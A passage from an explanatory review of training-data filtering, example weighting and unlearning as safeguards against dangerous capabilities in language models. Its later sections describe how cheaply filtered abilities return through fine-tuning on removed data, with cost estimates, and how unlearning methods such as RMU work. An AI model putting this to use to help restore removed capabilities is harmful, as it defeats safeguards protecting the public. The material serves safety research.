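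Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in astronomy texts, always followed by one word, and 100 times elsewhere, always followed by another. If a model can't tell the two settings apart, the best probability for each word is 50%. If the astronomy texts have a weight of 0.1, their 100 occurrences count as ten, and the best probability for the astronomical word is 10/110, or about 9%. Further training doesn't change this. Xu and colleagues similarly prove that when no boundary can separate the examples in a linear classifier, the example weights continue to determine the solution.

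A large network might use the surrounding text to tell the 200 occurrences apart. If it then trained for enough passes to fit them all, the example weights could lose their effect, as they did for cats and dogs.

Marosi and Antal tested this for a single pass through the data, using the chess models from their study of missing replies to check. In one set of models with 9.7 million parameters, they gave every reply to check a loss weight of 0.1. In another, they kept a tenth of the replies at full weight and dropped the rest from the loss. At equal background loss, the two sets differed by only 0.009 logits on average, or about 0.2 percentage points for a competence near 50%. The differences for the two random starts were 0.002 and 0.016 logits.

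The formula for corpus support predicts that giving examples a low weight has the same effect as removing most of them, because it depends only on the average weight of the skill's examples. In a single pass, a weight of 0.1 should therefore affect a rare domain roughly as much as a filter with 90% recall, which leaves a residual share of 0.1. To match a filter with 99% recall, a developer would need a weight of about 0.01.

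Marosi and Antal also fitted a curve to the delay in 50 chess models that had trained on only a fraction f of the replies to check. To reach a competence of 0.75, these models needed a background loss that was lower by about

0.77·(1 − f^0.28)

nats than the fully supervised models needed. That is 0.14 nats at f = 0.5, 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.48 at 0.03. If weights and fractions are interchangeable throughout this range, halving the weight already gives more than a third of the delay from a tenfold cut. But in all these cases the model does reach the level. The models trained on no replies at all had a competence of only 0.32 to 0.50, even late in training. A low positive weight delays a skill, whereas a weight of zero can keep the model from reaching a given level at all, unless the rest of the corpus teaches enough of it.

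The evidence for this equivalence comes from only one skill, one weight, one model size and two random starts. The equivalence may not hold for a domain that consists of many separate facts. Chess replies all draw on the same few rules, so a tenth of them can teach most of what the rest would. But if each of 1,000 facts appears in a single document, keeping a tenth of the documents removes 900 facts. A weight of 0.1 instead trains the model weakly on all 1,000, and nobody has tested whether the two models would score the same. The difference could matter for a dangerous domain, because a user may need one particular fact.

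It is also unknown how quickly a low weight loses its effect when a language model reads a corpus five or ten times. The experiments on fading used small labelled datasets and up to 10,000 epochs, far more passes than pretraining makes. The BERT result suggests that a few passes wouldn't be enough to remove the effect. A developer who relies on low weights in a long fine-tuning run on a small dataset has more reason to worry that the effect will fade.

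### Weights as a way of choosing data

Developers more often adjust how frequently a domain appears in the training data than how much weight each example gets. The two should have similar effects in a single pass through the data, but including a tenth of the examples takes a tenth of the compute, while giving every example a weight of 0.1 saves none. Developers use these methods mainly to improve models overall, so they seldom test for lost abilities.

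DSIR, which Xie, Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses estimated importance weights to pick a set of documents from a large corpus that resembles a target collection. They judged it mainly by how well models trained on the selected data did on the target tasks, so it remains unclear what the models lost in the domains that the method passed over.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) gives more relevant evidence. It trains a small model on a corpus divided into domains and raises a domain's weight when the small model does much worse there than a reference model. It updates the weights with a rule from Group DRO, one of the methods that Zhai and colleagues found to reach the same solution as plain training. DoReMi avoids that problem because it uses the small model only to find the weights. It then averages the weights over the run and samples a much larger model's training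 data in those proportions.

Xie, Pham and colleagues did measure loss in the domains that received less weight, and it was lower than with the original mixture in every domain. Reducing a domain's share therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at it. This is compatible with the delay in chess because DoReMi compares models after the same number of training steps, so faster progress on the rest of the corpus can make up for the missing examples. Marosi and Antal compare models at equal background loss, which removes that advantage. DoReMi also reduced the share of some domains but didn't remove any.

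Later work predicts the effect of a mixture before the main training run. *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) fits the loss in each domain as a function of all the domains' shares of the training data, and *RegMix* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains many small models on different mixtures to predict which will work best for a larger model. The first method could in principle estimate how much worse a model does in a domain when that domain's share falls. But the average loss in a domain depends largely on ordinary language that also appears in other domains, so a model could have a low average loss and still lack the specialised knowledge. Researchers using these methods would also have to test that knowledge to find out whether an ability survives.

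### Correcting a filter with weights

Weighting examples can also correct side effects of filtering. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes removing violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, an image generator. To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or violent content. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced images of almost only men, while the unfiltered version had favored men less strongly.

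A likely cause was that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too. The filter also deleted about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

OpenAI illustrates the correction with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Giving each dog picture a weight of two restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to predict whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight. A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2,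 or 4.

The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. A perfect one would recognise exactly which pictures the filter deletes, so all the surviving pictures would get the same weight and nothing would change. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could detect broad categories but couldn't reproduce the filter's decisions. Giving the remaining pictures of women more weight makes up for the number deleted, but it can't restore what only the deleted pictures showed.

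After the correction, the weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" in the captions were both within 1% of their original values. This check covers only the captions, so it doesn't show what a model learns from them. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the weights and found that it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples OpenAI had already identified. OpenAI gives no figures for that comparison or for whether the weights brought back any violent or sexual content.

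For its next generator, DALL·E 3, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. It made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less strict and added narrower ones for the most important categories, such as graphic sexual content. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the looser filters enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

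## Why are importance weights hard to estimate in high dimensions?

An importance weight is a ratio of two probabilities. OpenAI had to estimate the weights that corrected for DALL·E 2's filter because nobody knows how probable a particular picture is in either the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. Estimating each probability separately and then dividing works badly, because a small error in a tiny denominator can change the ratio greatly. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly from two samples, one from the training distribution and one from the target.

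### Estimating a ratio from two samples

*Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) proposed *kernel mean matching*, which chooses the weights so that the weighted training sample has the same average features as the target sample. If the features of a house are its floor area and the square of that area, both averages must match. A kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, lets the method match many features without listing them. In *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* (2009), Gretton, Smola and colleagues found that the correction helped most when the model was simpler than the data might suggest. This agrees with the theory that weights matter most for misspecified models.

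KLIEP (Sugiyama et al., 2008) fits a formula for the weight w(x) by maximizing the average of ln w(x) over the target sample while keeping the average weight over the training sample at 1.

OpenAI used a classifier. Suppose it learns to tell n_S training examples from n_T target examples, and gives input x a probability P(T|x) of coming from the target and P(S|x) of coming from the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds P(T|x)/P(S|x) equal the ratio of the two distributions at x times n_T/n_S, so

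w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) = (n_S/n_T) · P(T|x)/P(S|x)

A data filter rounds importance weights to 0 or 1. If the target is the corpus without its medical documents, a document's ideal weight is proportional to its probability of not being medical. A page with a 30% chance of being medical should count 0.7 times as much as one that is certainly not medical, but a filter must keep or delete it. Developers also select data for general quality this way. According to *DsDm* (2024), the classifier-based method built to choose GPT-3's training data was also used for Google's PaLM and for The Pile, a large public text collection.

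Rounding makes a filter insensitive to most errors in the ratio. If a page's true odds are a thousandth of the threshold, overestimating them tenfold doesn't change the filter's decision. Near the threshold, however, an error can make the filter miss a document from the removed domain or delete a harmless one. O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 corresponds to odds of about 1 to 94, so their filter would delete a page with true odds of 1 to 500 if the classifier overestimated those odds sixfold.

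### A small shift in many inputs

Even exact weights can be nearly useless. Suppose that each training example consists of d independent inputs, all following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). In the target, every input has a mean of 0.3 instead. Dividing the two densities gives

w(x) = exp(0.3·Σxᵢ − 0.045d)

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. The usual formula is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals n if all n weights are the same and 1 if a single example has all the weight. In this example the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight, or *second moment*, is exp(0.09d). In a large sample, the effective sample size is therefore about

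n·exp(−0.09d)

| Inputs (d) | Effective sample size, as a share of n | Accuracy of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 56% |
| 10 | 41% | 68% |
| 30 | 6.7% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.012% | 93% |

The last column shows how accurately the best possible classifier can tell the two distributions apart, given equal numbers of examples from each. With one input, the classifier does little better than guessing. With 100 inputs, the small differences in each input add up, and a million training examples are worth only about 120 from the target. About one training example in 740 has a weight above 90, and these examples carry half the total weight.

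Estimating the weights adds further error. Suppose we know that both distributions are normal with standard deviation 1, and use 1,000 examples of each to estimate only their means. The estimated weight of a typical training example is then off by about 16% with ten inputs and by a factor of about 1.6 with 100 inputs, because the errors from all the inputs add up in the exponent.

### How many examples are enough

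Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) prove in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that weighted training can have guarantees even when the weights have no upper limit, provided that their second moment is finite. The second moment matters because it limits the standard error of the model's weighted average loss. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, that standard error is at most √(second moment / n), where n is the number of examples. Using this bound to guarantee a standard error of 0.01 takes about 25,000 examples with ten inputs and 81 million with 100.

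This guarantee can require far more data than necessary. In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the sample needed is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, here the average of ln w(x) over the target distribution. In the normal example, KL is 0.045d, so with 100 inputs exp(KL) is about 90, whereas the second moment is about 8,100.

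The two criteria differ because the second moment depends heavily on extremely rare weights. With 100 inputs, half of the second moment comes from weights above 730,000, which occur about once in a billion training examples. An estimate can be accurate without any of them. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that taking logarithms reduces their influence, and exp(KL) can be arbitrarily many times smaller than the second moment.

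The figure of 90 is only a rough guide, because ln w(x) typically varies by about 3 around its average in the target, which changes w(x) by a factor of about 20. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for estimating the probability of a rare event. But under both criteria, the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, exp(KL) is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, far more than the number of tokens in any training corpus.

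A sample may be too small without showing any sign of it. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a training distribution that is uniform over N values and a target that puts just over half its probability on one of them. Until that value appears in the training sample, every example has a weight of ½ and the effective sample size equals the actual sample size, even though the sample misses just over half of the target. The weights average ½ instead of 1, but someone who knows them only up to a constant factor can't detect this. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total, but use the same example to show that this check can also fail. A removed domain with very few surviving documents could go unnoticed in the same way.

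### Why overlap becomes implausible

Many statistical guarantees need *strict overlap*, a stronger version of the overlap condition in which an input's probability of coming from either of the two groups being compared always lies between some fixed η and 1 − η. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines what this implies for studies that compare treated and untreated people. Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the groups apart with an accuracy above 1 − η. Normally distributed inputs can't satisfy the condition unless the two groups have the same distribution, because the ratio of two different normal densities can become arbitrarily large or small far from the centre.

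For other distributions, strict overlap forces the groups' means closer together as the number of inputs, d, grows. Suppose η is 0.1, the groups are of equal size and the inputs are independent with standard deviation 1. The gap between the groups' means, averaged across inputs, can then be at most 2.67/√d, which is 0.27 with 100 inputs and 0.027 with 10,000.

Researchers often respond by *trimming*, which restricts a study to the region where both groups are reasonably common. D'Amour and colleagues show that trimming may leave little data. If a classifier can separate the groups with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the people have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of belonging to a given group.

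Using fewer inputs also has a drawback. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), discussing work by D'Amour and colleagues, explains that measuring more about each person makes it more plausible that the treated and untreated are comparable given those measurements, but makes overlap less plausible. A similar tradeoff arises with language models. Filtering out medical text changes which word is likely to follow "a cold". Including the whole document as context would reduce this change, but the filtered corpus would then lack most of the medical contexts.

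Overlap is easier to achieve when two distributions differ in only a few properties of the input. Suppose a filter misses medical documents purely at random, so that a document's chance of surviving depends only on whether it is medical. If medicine was 1% of the original corpus and one in 1,000 medical documents survives, the survivors need a weight of 1,000, and the effective sample size is still about 9% of the actual sample size, regardless of document length. But a filtered corpus of ten million documents would contain only about 100 medical ones, and weighting them adds no information. Real filters also don't miss documents at random, and the documents they miss may be much less useful for learning medicine than those they delete.

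### When a classifier separates the samples too well

A classifier can be almost perfect at telling two samples apart and still give very bad weights. If it gives odds of a million to one in favor of the sample an example came from, its loss on that example is about 0.000001 nats. Raising the odds to a billion to one lowers the loss by less than that, but makes the weight a thousand times larger. Training therefore does almost nothing to move the classifier toward the right weight.

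*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the *density-chasm problem*. They found that it typically appears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds about 20 nats, which the normal example reaches at about 440 inputs. It can also appear with a single input. When they compared an extremely narrow normal distribution with a broad one, 10,000 samples from each gave a poor estimate, even though the classifier had the right form and only one parameter to learn. Over the range they tested, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly.

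To fix this, they construct a chain of intermediate samples, each slightly closer to the target than the last. They train a classifier to separate each neighbouring pair, then multiply the estimated ratios. In the test with one input, this method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000, and in a test with 320 inputs it remained accurate at 80 nats. However, each classifier learns from only one part of the chain but must estimate ratios for inputs from all of it. This caused no problem in their experiments, but they can't fully explain why. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) instead trains one classifier to distinguish several distributions at once.

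Better estimates of the weights don't increase the effective sample size, because the exact weights in the example with normal distributions are just as uneven. A developer who only wants to filter has less need for accurate weights, since a filter works well with a classifier that separates the domains cleanly, even if its odds are inaccurate.

### Limiting the largest weights

*Clipping* replaces every weight above some limit with that limit. In the normal example with 100 inputs, clipping at 90 raises the effective sample size from 0.012% of n to 1.8%. It also introduces bias, because the clipped examples should carry half of the total weight but now carry about a fifth. The estimate is therefore for a different target from the intended one.

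Limiting the weights affects examples from a removed domain most, because they are the rarest in training and need the largest weights. If the residual share is 0.001, the correct weight is 1,000, so a limit of 90 makes each surviving document count only 9% as much as it should.

Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that the bias disappears if the limit on the weights rises at the right rate as the sample grows. Kernel ridge regression then learns almost as fast as it would with bounded weights. But their theorem assumes very large weights are rarer than in the normal example. Their paper also summarises Cortes and colleagues' advice to balance the average distance from the true weights against the second moment of the weights actually used.

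### Comparing fewer features

Developers can also calculate weights from a simplified description of each input. DSIR, as Xie, Santurkar and colleagues explain in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023), describes a document by counting its words and pairs of adjacent words. It works in four steps:

1. A hash function assigns each word and pair to one of 10,000 buckets, and the program counts how many fall into each.
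2. The program estimates how often each bucket occurs in the target collection and in the raw corpus.
3. For every word or pair in a document, it divides the bucket's target frequency by its raw frequency. Multiplying these ratios gives the document's weight.
4. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each weight and keeps the documents with the highest totals, which amounts to drawing documents without replacement in proportion to their weights.

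Calculating the weights for the whole of The Pile took 4.36 hours, and the other steps took a few minutes.

The counts retain little of a document's meaning. Unrelated words can share a bucket. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) gives the example of "I love Montreal", where the pairs "I love" and "love Montreal" land in the same bucket. Two medical pages with the same vocabulary can get similar weights even if one gives correct advice and the other dangerous advice. A page that explains an illness in everyday words may look non-medical.

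DSIR also favours short documents. In the normal example, each added input lowers the logarithm of a training example's weight by 0.045 on average, and a few enormous weights make up for the many small ones. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that each word or word pair in a typical raw document likewise lowers its DSIR score on average, so long documents tend to score lower. Dividing the score by the number of words and pairs reduces this effect, but models trained on data chosen with the corrected score did worse on LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test, which was not part of the target.

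Using fewer features makes the ratio easier to estimate, but it increases the effective sample size only if it discards part of the difference between the distributions. In the normal example, the sum of the 100 inputs determines the weight exactly, so using only the sum leaves the effective sample size at 0.012%. Keeping only the first ten inputs raises it to 41%, because the weights then ignore the shift in the other 90. Ignoring that shift is harmless if those 90 inputs don't affect the right answer, but otherwise the weighted data still represent the wrong target.

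Features from a trained neural network may capture meaning better than word counts, but the network may have discarded distinctions that matter for the weights. This is especially risky when the features come from a filtered model and the weights are for the domain it was filtered to remove. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models, for example, had trouble telling one medical subject from another. Weights based on such a model's internal states might restore the right overall amount of medicine but leave the balance between its branches wrong.

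## How easily does the ability return?

Training a filtered model on the removed examples shows how much of the ability it was missing. The fewer examples it needs to reach a given level of ability, compared with an untrained model, the more it had already learned from other text.

### Resistant and cheap to reverse

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of biology papers, about 0.055% as many tokens as in pretraining. They report that the models remained resistant throughout, which in EleutherAI's usage means that they still scored below the unfiltered model after a given amount of this training. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, which suggests that the knowledge was missing and not just hidden.

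Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. According to Marosi and Antal, this took less than 0.2% of the number of tokens used in pretraining. For the largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 36 billion tokens, that is less than about 72 million tokens.

The type of filter affected the number of tokens needed to recover the ability much less than it affected the compute slowdown. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 200 times as large with token removal as with document filtering, but the model trained with token removal needed about nine times as many tokens to recover.

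Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the effect of the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost less than 100 dollars. One of the fine-tuning runs took about ten hours on a single H200 AI processor, which comes to about 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour. Calculating the time from the number of arithmetic operations gives a similar result. The cost estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable papers and knows how to fine-tune a model.

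Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens of training as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as still resistant after that much training. Recovering any performance still missing would cost more, but even ten times as much training would cost only 500 dollars.

A filter can therefore be more resistant than other safeguards for open-weight models and still be cheap to reverse. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred training steps, while these models went through 10,000. Yet reversing the filter costs much less than pretraining, which would cost about 90,000 dollars at the same price per token. Only one person has to pay, because anyone who restores an open-weight model can share it.

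### Returning the missing chess replies

Marosi and Antal measured recovery more closely in chess models that had never been trained to predict replies to check. They restored these replies as training targets at various points in training and counted the tokens until the model gave legal moves 60% of its probability when in check. The *acquisition cost* is this count divided by the number an untrained model of the same size needs to reach the same level.

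The most advanced saved version of each model needed at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens required to learn the ability from scratch, depending on the model. One model with 64 million parameters needed about 270,000 tokens, containing roughly 19,000 replies to check, compared with 110 million tokens from scratch.

The saved versions of the models lacked some running averages that the training procedure uses, so Marosi and Antal spent 50 steps rebuilding them before returning the replies to check to the training data. Including those steps raises the range to between 3.1% and 7.5%. The lower range, which excludes them, better measures how many examples the models needed, because the 50 steps included no training on those replies.

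The models mainly learned from the replies that they had to deal with a check. In the 64-million-parameter model, about a million tokens of training reduced the probability of moves that ignore the check from 48% to 14%. Most of the lost probability shifted to legal king moves. The model's most probable legal reply matched the player's move about as often as before, in 62% to 64% of positions, so the model had evidently already learned which replies were good.

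In another experiment, Marosi and Antal isolated the change that training on the returned replies had made to one version's parameters and added it to later versions of the same model, without training them further. The change was only 1.5% as large as the parameters, but it raised the probability of legal moves to between 58% and 65% in every later version. It had no effect on a model that had started from different random parameters, so it worked only in combination with what the original model had already learned.

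### A scrambled rule for comparison

To test whether trained models simply learn any new chess rule faster than untrained ones, Marosi and Antal also taught their models a scrambled rule that replaced each correct reply to check with a fixed different move. Trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, although the two rules were about equally hard for untrained models to learn.

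The table shows how the two token counts changed in a separate set of runs, as a model with 9.7 million parameters progressed. Each is given as a percentage of the number of tokens an untrained model needs to learn the real rule.

| Background loss when the replies returned | Real rule | Scrambled rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.21 nats | 24% | 38% |
| 2.04 nats | 11% | 27% |
| 1.83 nats | 0.8% | 10% |

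At 1.83 nats, the model learned the scrambled rule with a tenth of the tokens an untrained model needed. This reduction presumably comes from general abilities, such as working out the position from the moves. The real rule took about a thirteenth as many tokens as the scrambled one, so most of the model's advantage was specific to chess as people play it. The comparison may overstate the chess-specific part, because the scrambled rule contradicts what the model has learned about sensible moves, and unlearning that may take extra training.

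Knowledge of facts can also return quickly. Marosi and Antal trained two 7-billion-parameter models on web text without training them to predict the names of countries' capitals. When they then trained the latest saved versions to predict these names, the models reached the chosen level with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens needed from scratch. The models needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list of capitals as to learn the real one, compared with 1.3 times as many when training from scratch. However, the capitals' names had stayed in the text as context, so the models may have already learned which names belong together. Deleting the documents might have left them with less of a head start.

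### Why a low score says little about the cost

The cost of restoring a skill depends on how well a model with the same background loss would perform if it had trained on the skill from the start. Marosi and Antal call the amount by which such a model exceeds the chosen level, in logits, the *surplus*. Each logit of surplus lowered the acquisition cost about tenfold in chess and web text, and fourfold in molecules. For chess, their fitted curve is roughly

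acquisition cost = 0.30 · 10^(−1.12 · surplus)

Suppose the chosen level is 60% and the fully supervised model assigns 85% of its probability to legal moves. The log odds are 0.41 and 1.73, so the surplus is about 1.3 logits and the predicted cost is about 1%. If the surplus were zero, the predicted cost would be 30%.

The formula applies only once the fully supervised model has reached the chosen level. If the examples return earlier, the filtered model must first make the same general progress, and it reaches that level at about the same background loss as a model that had the examples all along. This is probably why the three least advanced versions of each capitals model never reached the level during their training.

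The filtered model's score changes much less than the surplus. In chess models with 64 million parameters, the probability of a legal reply rose only from 28% to 44% as training without the replies increased from 97 million to 644 million tokens, while the acquisition cost fell from 11% to 0.25%. The ability to close rings in molecules also returned within a few training steps, from a probability near zero.

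Marosi and Antal tested this on 207 cases in which the model's score was near its floor. They compared pairs of cases within the same kind of data and asked in which one the ability would be harder to restore. The surplus predicted this correctly for 85% of pairs, background loss for 77% and the model's score for 53%, hardly better than guessing. A developer therefore can't use a near-chance score in the removed domain as evidence that the ability would be hard to restore. Calculating the surplus requires a model trained with the domain, though small models could provide an estimate.

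A filter that misses some of the domain's data also reduces the training needed to recover the ability. Chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check needed a quarter as much further training as models with the same background loss that had trained on none.

### Rust terms and working Rust programs

How easily an ability appears to return can depend greatly on the test used to measure recovery. Marosi and Antal's Rust-filtered model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of tokens. This came to 9.4 million tokens of unfiltered text, of which only about 21,000 were Rust. The model had also seen about 259,000 Rust tokens during pretraining, in documents the filter missed.

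The ability to write code that compiles, meaning that it can be turned into a runnable program, took much longer to return. Marosi and Antal tested this by having the models complete 212 Rust functions, with ten attempts at each. At first, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After 126 million more tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting terms, but still only 20% of its attempts compiled. After 500 million, equal to about 13% of its original training, it reached 37%, while the unfiltered model reached 41% after training on the same additional text.

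One mistake can stop a whole function from compiling, so a model may need to eliminate most of its errors before its compile rate rises. A program can also compile without doing its task correctly. At the end, only 6% of the filtered model's programs and 8% of the unfiltered model's passed tests of correctness.

Rust terms returned rapidly, whereas O'Brien and colleagues still found resistance after 305 million tokens of biology papers. Differences between the domains may partly explain this. Rust shares a lot with other programming languages, and a few rules govern many of its terms, so a few thousand lines of code can demonstrate most of its syntax. The biology questions cover many separate facts, and a few papers can't supply the facts in thousands of others. But the filtered Rust model had also trained on only about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion in the biology experiment,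 so the two results don't show what would happen if only the domain differed.

### Do larger models recover more easily?

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to match the unfiltered model. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. Their different pretraining budgets could explain the disagreement. Rathi and Radford gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, so their larger models trained on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues used about 315 billion tokens at every size.

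We can estimate the effect of the budgets by measuring in tokens how much training the protein models needed to recover, then dividing by each kind of budget. The results are ranges because Maiwald and colleagues tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Tokens needed to recover | Share of 315 billion tokens | Share of 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | 9–13% |
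| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 7–8% |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.3–2.2% |

The number of tokens rose two- to fivefold while the number of parameters rose twentyfold. The share therefore rises if the budget is fixed and falls if the budget is proportional to model size. This difference in budgets is enough to explain the opposite trends.

This calculation assumes that the protein models would have needed the same number of tokens to recover after shorter pretraining, so it doesn't fully settle the question. Filtering widened the gap throughout pretraining, so a model that stopped earlier would have had less to recover. The smallest model in the table would have stopped after 3 billion tokens. The fall in the last column would disappear only if shorter pretraining reduced the number of tokens this model needed to recover by four to ten times as much as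 it reduced the largest model's. That seems unlikely but possible, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

The two teams may even agree that larger models need more tokens to recover the ability. Rathi and Radford's largest model had about thirty times the pretraining budget of their smallest, so it also needed more tokens unless the share of that budget needed for recovery fell by more than a factor of thirty.

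Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models improved more with each step of further training, but filtering had also put them further behind, so they needed more tokens to catch up. Marosi and Antal mostly avoid the effect of this larger gap by measuring how much training it takes to reach a fixed level. At the same surplus, a tenfold increase in parameters roughly halved the training needed. But when they measured how much training it took to close half of the gap after removing astronomy, Rust or Chinese, they found no trend with size. In models with 20 million to 300 million parameters, 11 of 12 runs closed half of the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the domain tokens needed when training from scratch, and the twelfth ended before reaching that point.

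For someone trying to restore a removed ability, the total compute required matters more than the number of tokens as a share of pretraining. Each token takes more compute in a larger model, so the total rises with model size unless the number of tokens needed falls at least as fast. Restoring the ability in a larger model may therefore take more compute, but a smaller fraction of what the developer used to train it.

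### Information in the prompt

A user doesn't have to retrain a filtered model to get answers from it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did well on the open-book test, which put an abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to the filter made the models worse at using the abstract. But none of the safeguards, alone or combined, remained effective when the researchers fine-tuned the model on biology papers and then also gave it the abstract.

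Many AI systems can now search the web and add what they find to the prompt. For these systems, filtering protects best when the answers are hard to find online. The open-book test doesn't show how well a filtered model would search, because the researchers chose the right abstract for it. A model that doesn't know a field's vocabulary might search for the wrong thing or fail to recognise a useful paper. But it could learn the vocabulary from its first few results.

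O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably adds little, since a person could use the same tool without the model. This is convincing when one paper answers the question in a sentence, but less so when the answer is spread over dozens of technical papers, because a capable model could read them faster than a beginner and explain them. The open-book questions don't test whether a model can combine and explain many papers in this way.

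The same weakness can be useful in a model that stays on a company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. A vaccine researcher would get answers based on that research, while other users would get only what the model learned from the filtered corpus. This restriction doesn't work for open-weight models, because the user decides what goes into the prompt.

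### Access to the missing data

Fine-tuning and search both require the missing text, so once computing is cheap, getting that text becomes the main obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may have to be combined with controls on the models themselves or on the data needed to retrain them. Because their models learned little about one viral family from another, withholding the data on one family could keep a model poor at predicting that family's proteins even if data on other viruses is public.

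Data is harder to control when it is already public. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, and anything a developer filters out of a web corpus was online when someone collected the corpus. An attacker still has to find the filtered material among hundreds of millions of documents and judge which ones are reliable.

Access controls can do more to protect unpublished research, but filtering adds little there because a model trained on public text would not have learned it. Combining the two measures helps most when the relevant documents are public but scattered or hard for a beginner to recognise. Fifty dollars of computing would then be a small part of what it takes to restore the ability, because someone would first have to find the right documents.

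## Is leaving data out more thorough than unlearning it after training?

A filter has to be ready before training starts, and a developer who later finds a gap in it can fix it only by training the model again. *Unlearning* instead changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. It also needs far fewer labels than a filter, which has to check every document. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suppressed nearly all of a model's Korean with labelled text amounting to less than 0.01% of its training data. But a model may regain an unlearned ability more easily than it would learn one it never had.

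### Exact and approximate unlearning

*Exact unlearning* means training a new model on everything except the unwanted data. The idea comes from privacy research, where a company may have to delete one person's records and knows which training examples they are. Nobody has a complete list of the examples about a subject like virology, so exact unlearning of a subject amounts to filtering it out of the training data, with the errors that filters make.

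*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing model with a small amount of further training. The simplest method is *gradient ascent*. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and gradient ascent reverses this for examples from the removed domain. Because a loss of −ln p has no upper limit, ascent alone can go on changing the model until it is useless for everything. Developers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on the retained domains and minimise

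(loss on the retained domains) − (loss on the removed domain)

A gentler variant trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on text from the removed domain, which gives the training a fixed target.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, which Li and colleagues published together with the WMDP benchmark, works on the model's internal state instead of its predictions. Let h(x) be that state at a chosen layer for a passage x, h₀(x) the state before unlearning, and r a fixed vector with a random direction. RMU minimises the sum of two averages:

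- ‖h(x) − r‖² over passages from the removed domain;
- ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over passages from the retained domains.

The later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless signal for every passage about the removed domain. The domain knowledge stored in those layers may survive, which would help explain why the ability can return quickly.

### The retrained model as a standard

Tests of approximate unlearning usually compare the unlearned model with one trained without the data. TOFU (Maini et al., 2024) does this with questions about invented authors, and MUSE, from the same year, uses news articles and books. The unlearned model should score about the same as the model trained without the data, which may be above zero. Suppose a model that has never seen a woman's records guesses her nationality correctly 30% of the time from her surname. An unlearned model that is right only 2% of the time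 must have learned to avoid the correct answer, which reveals that her records were in its training data.

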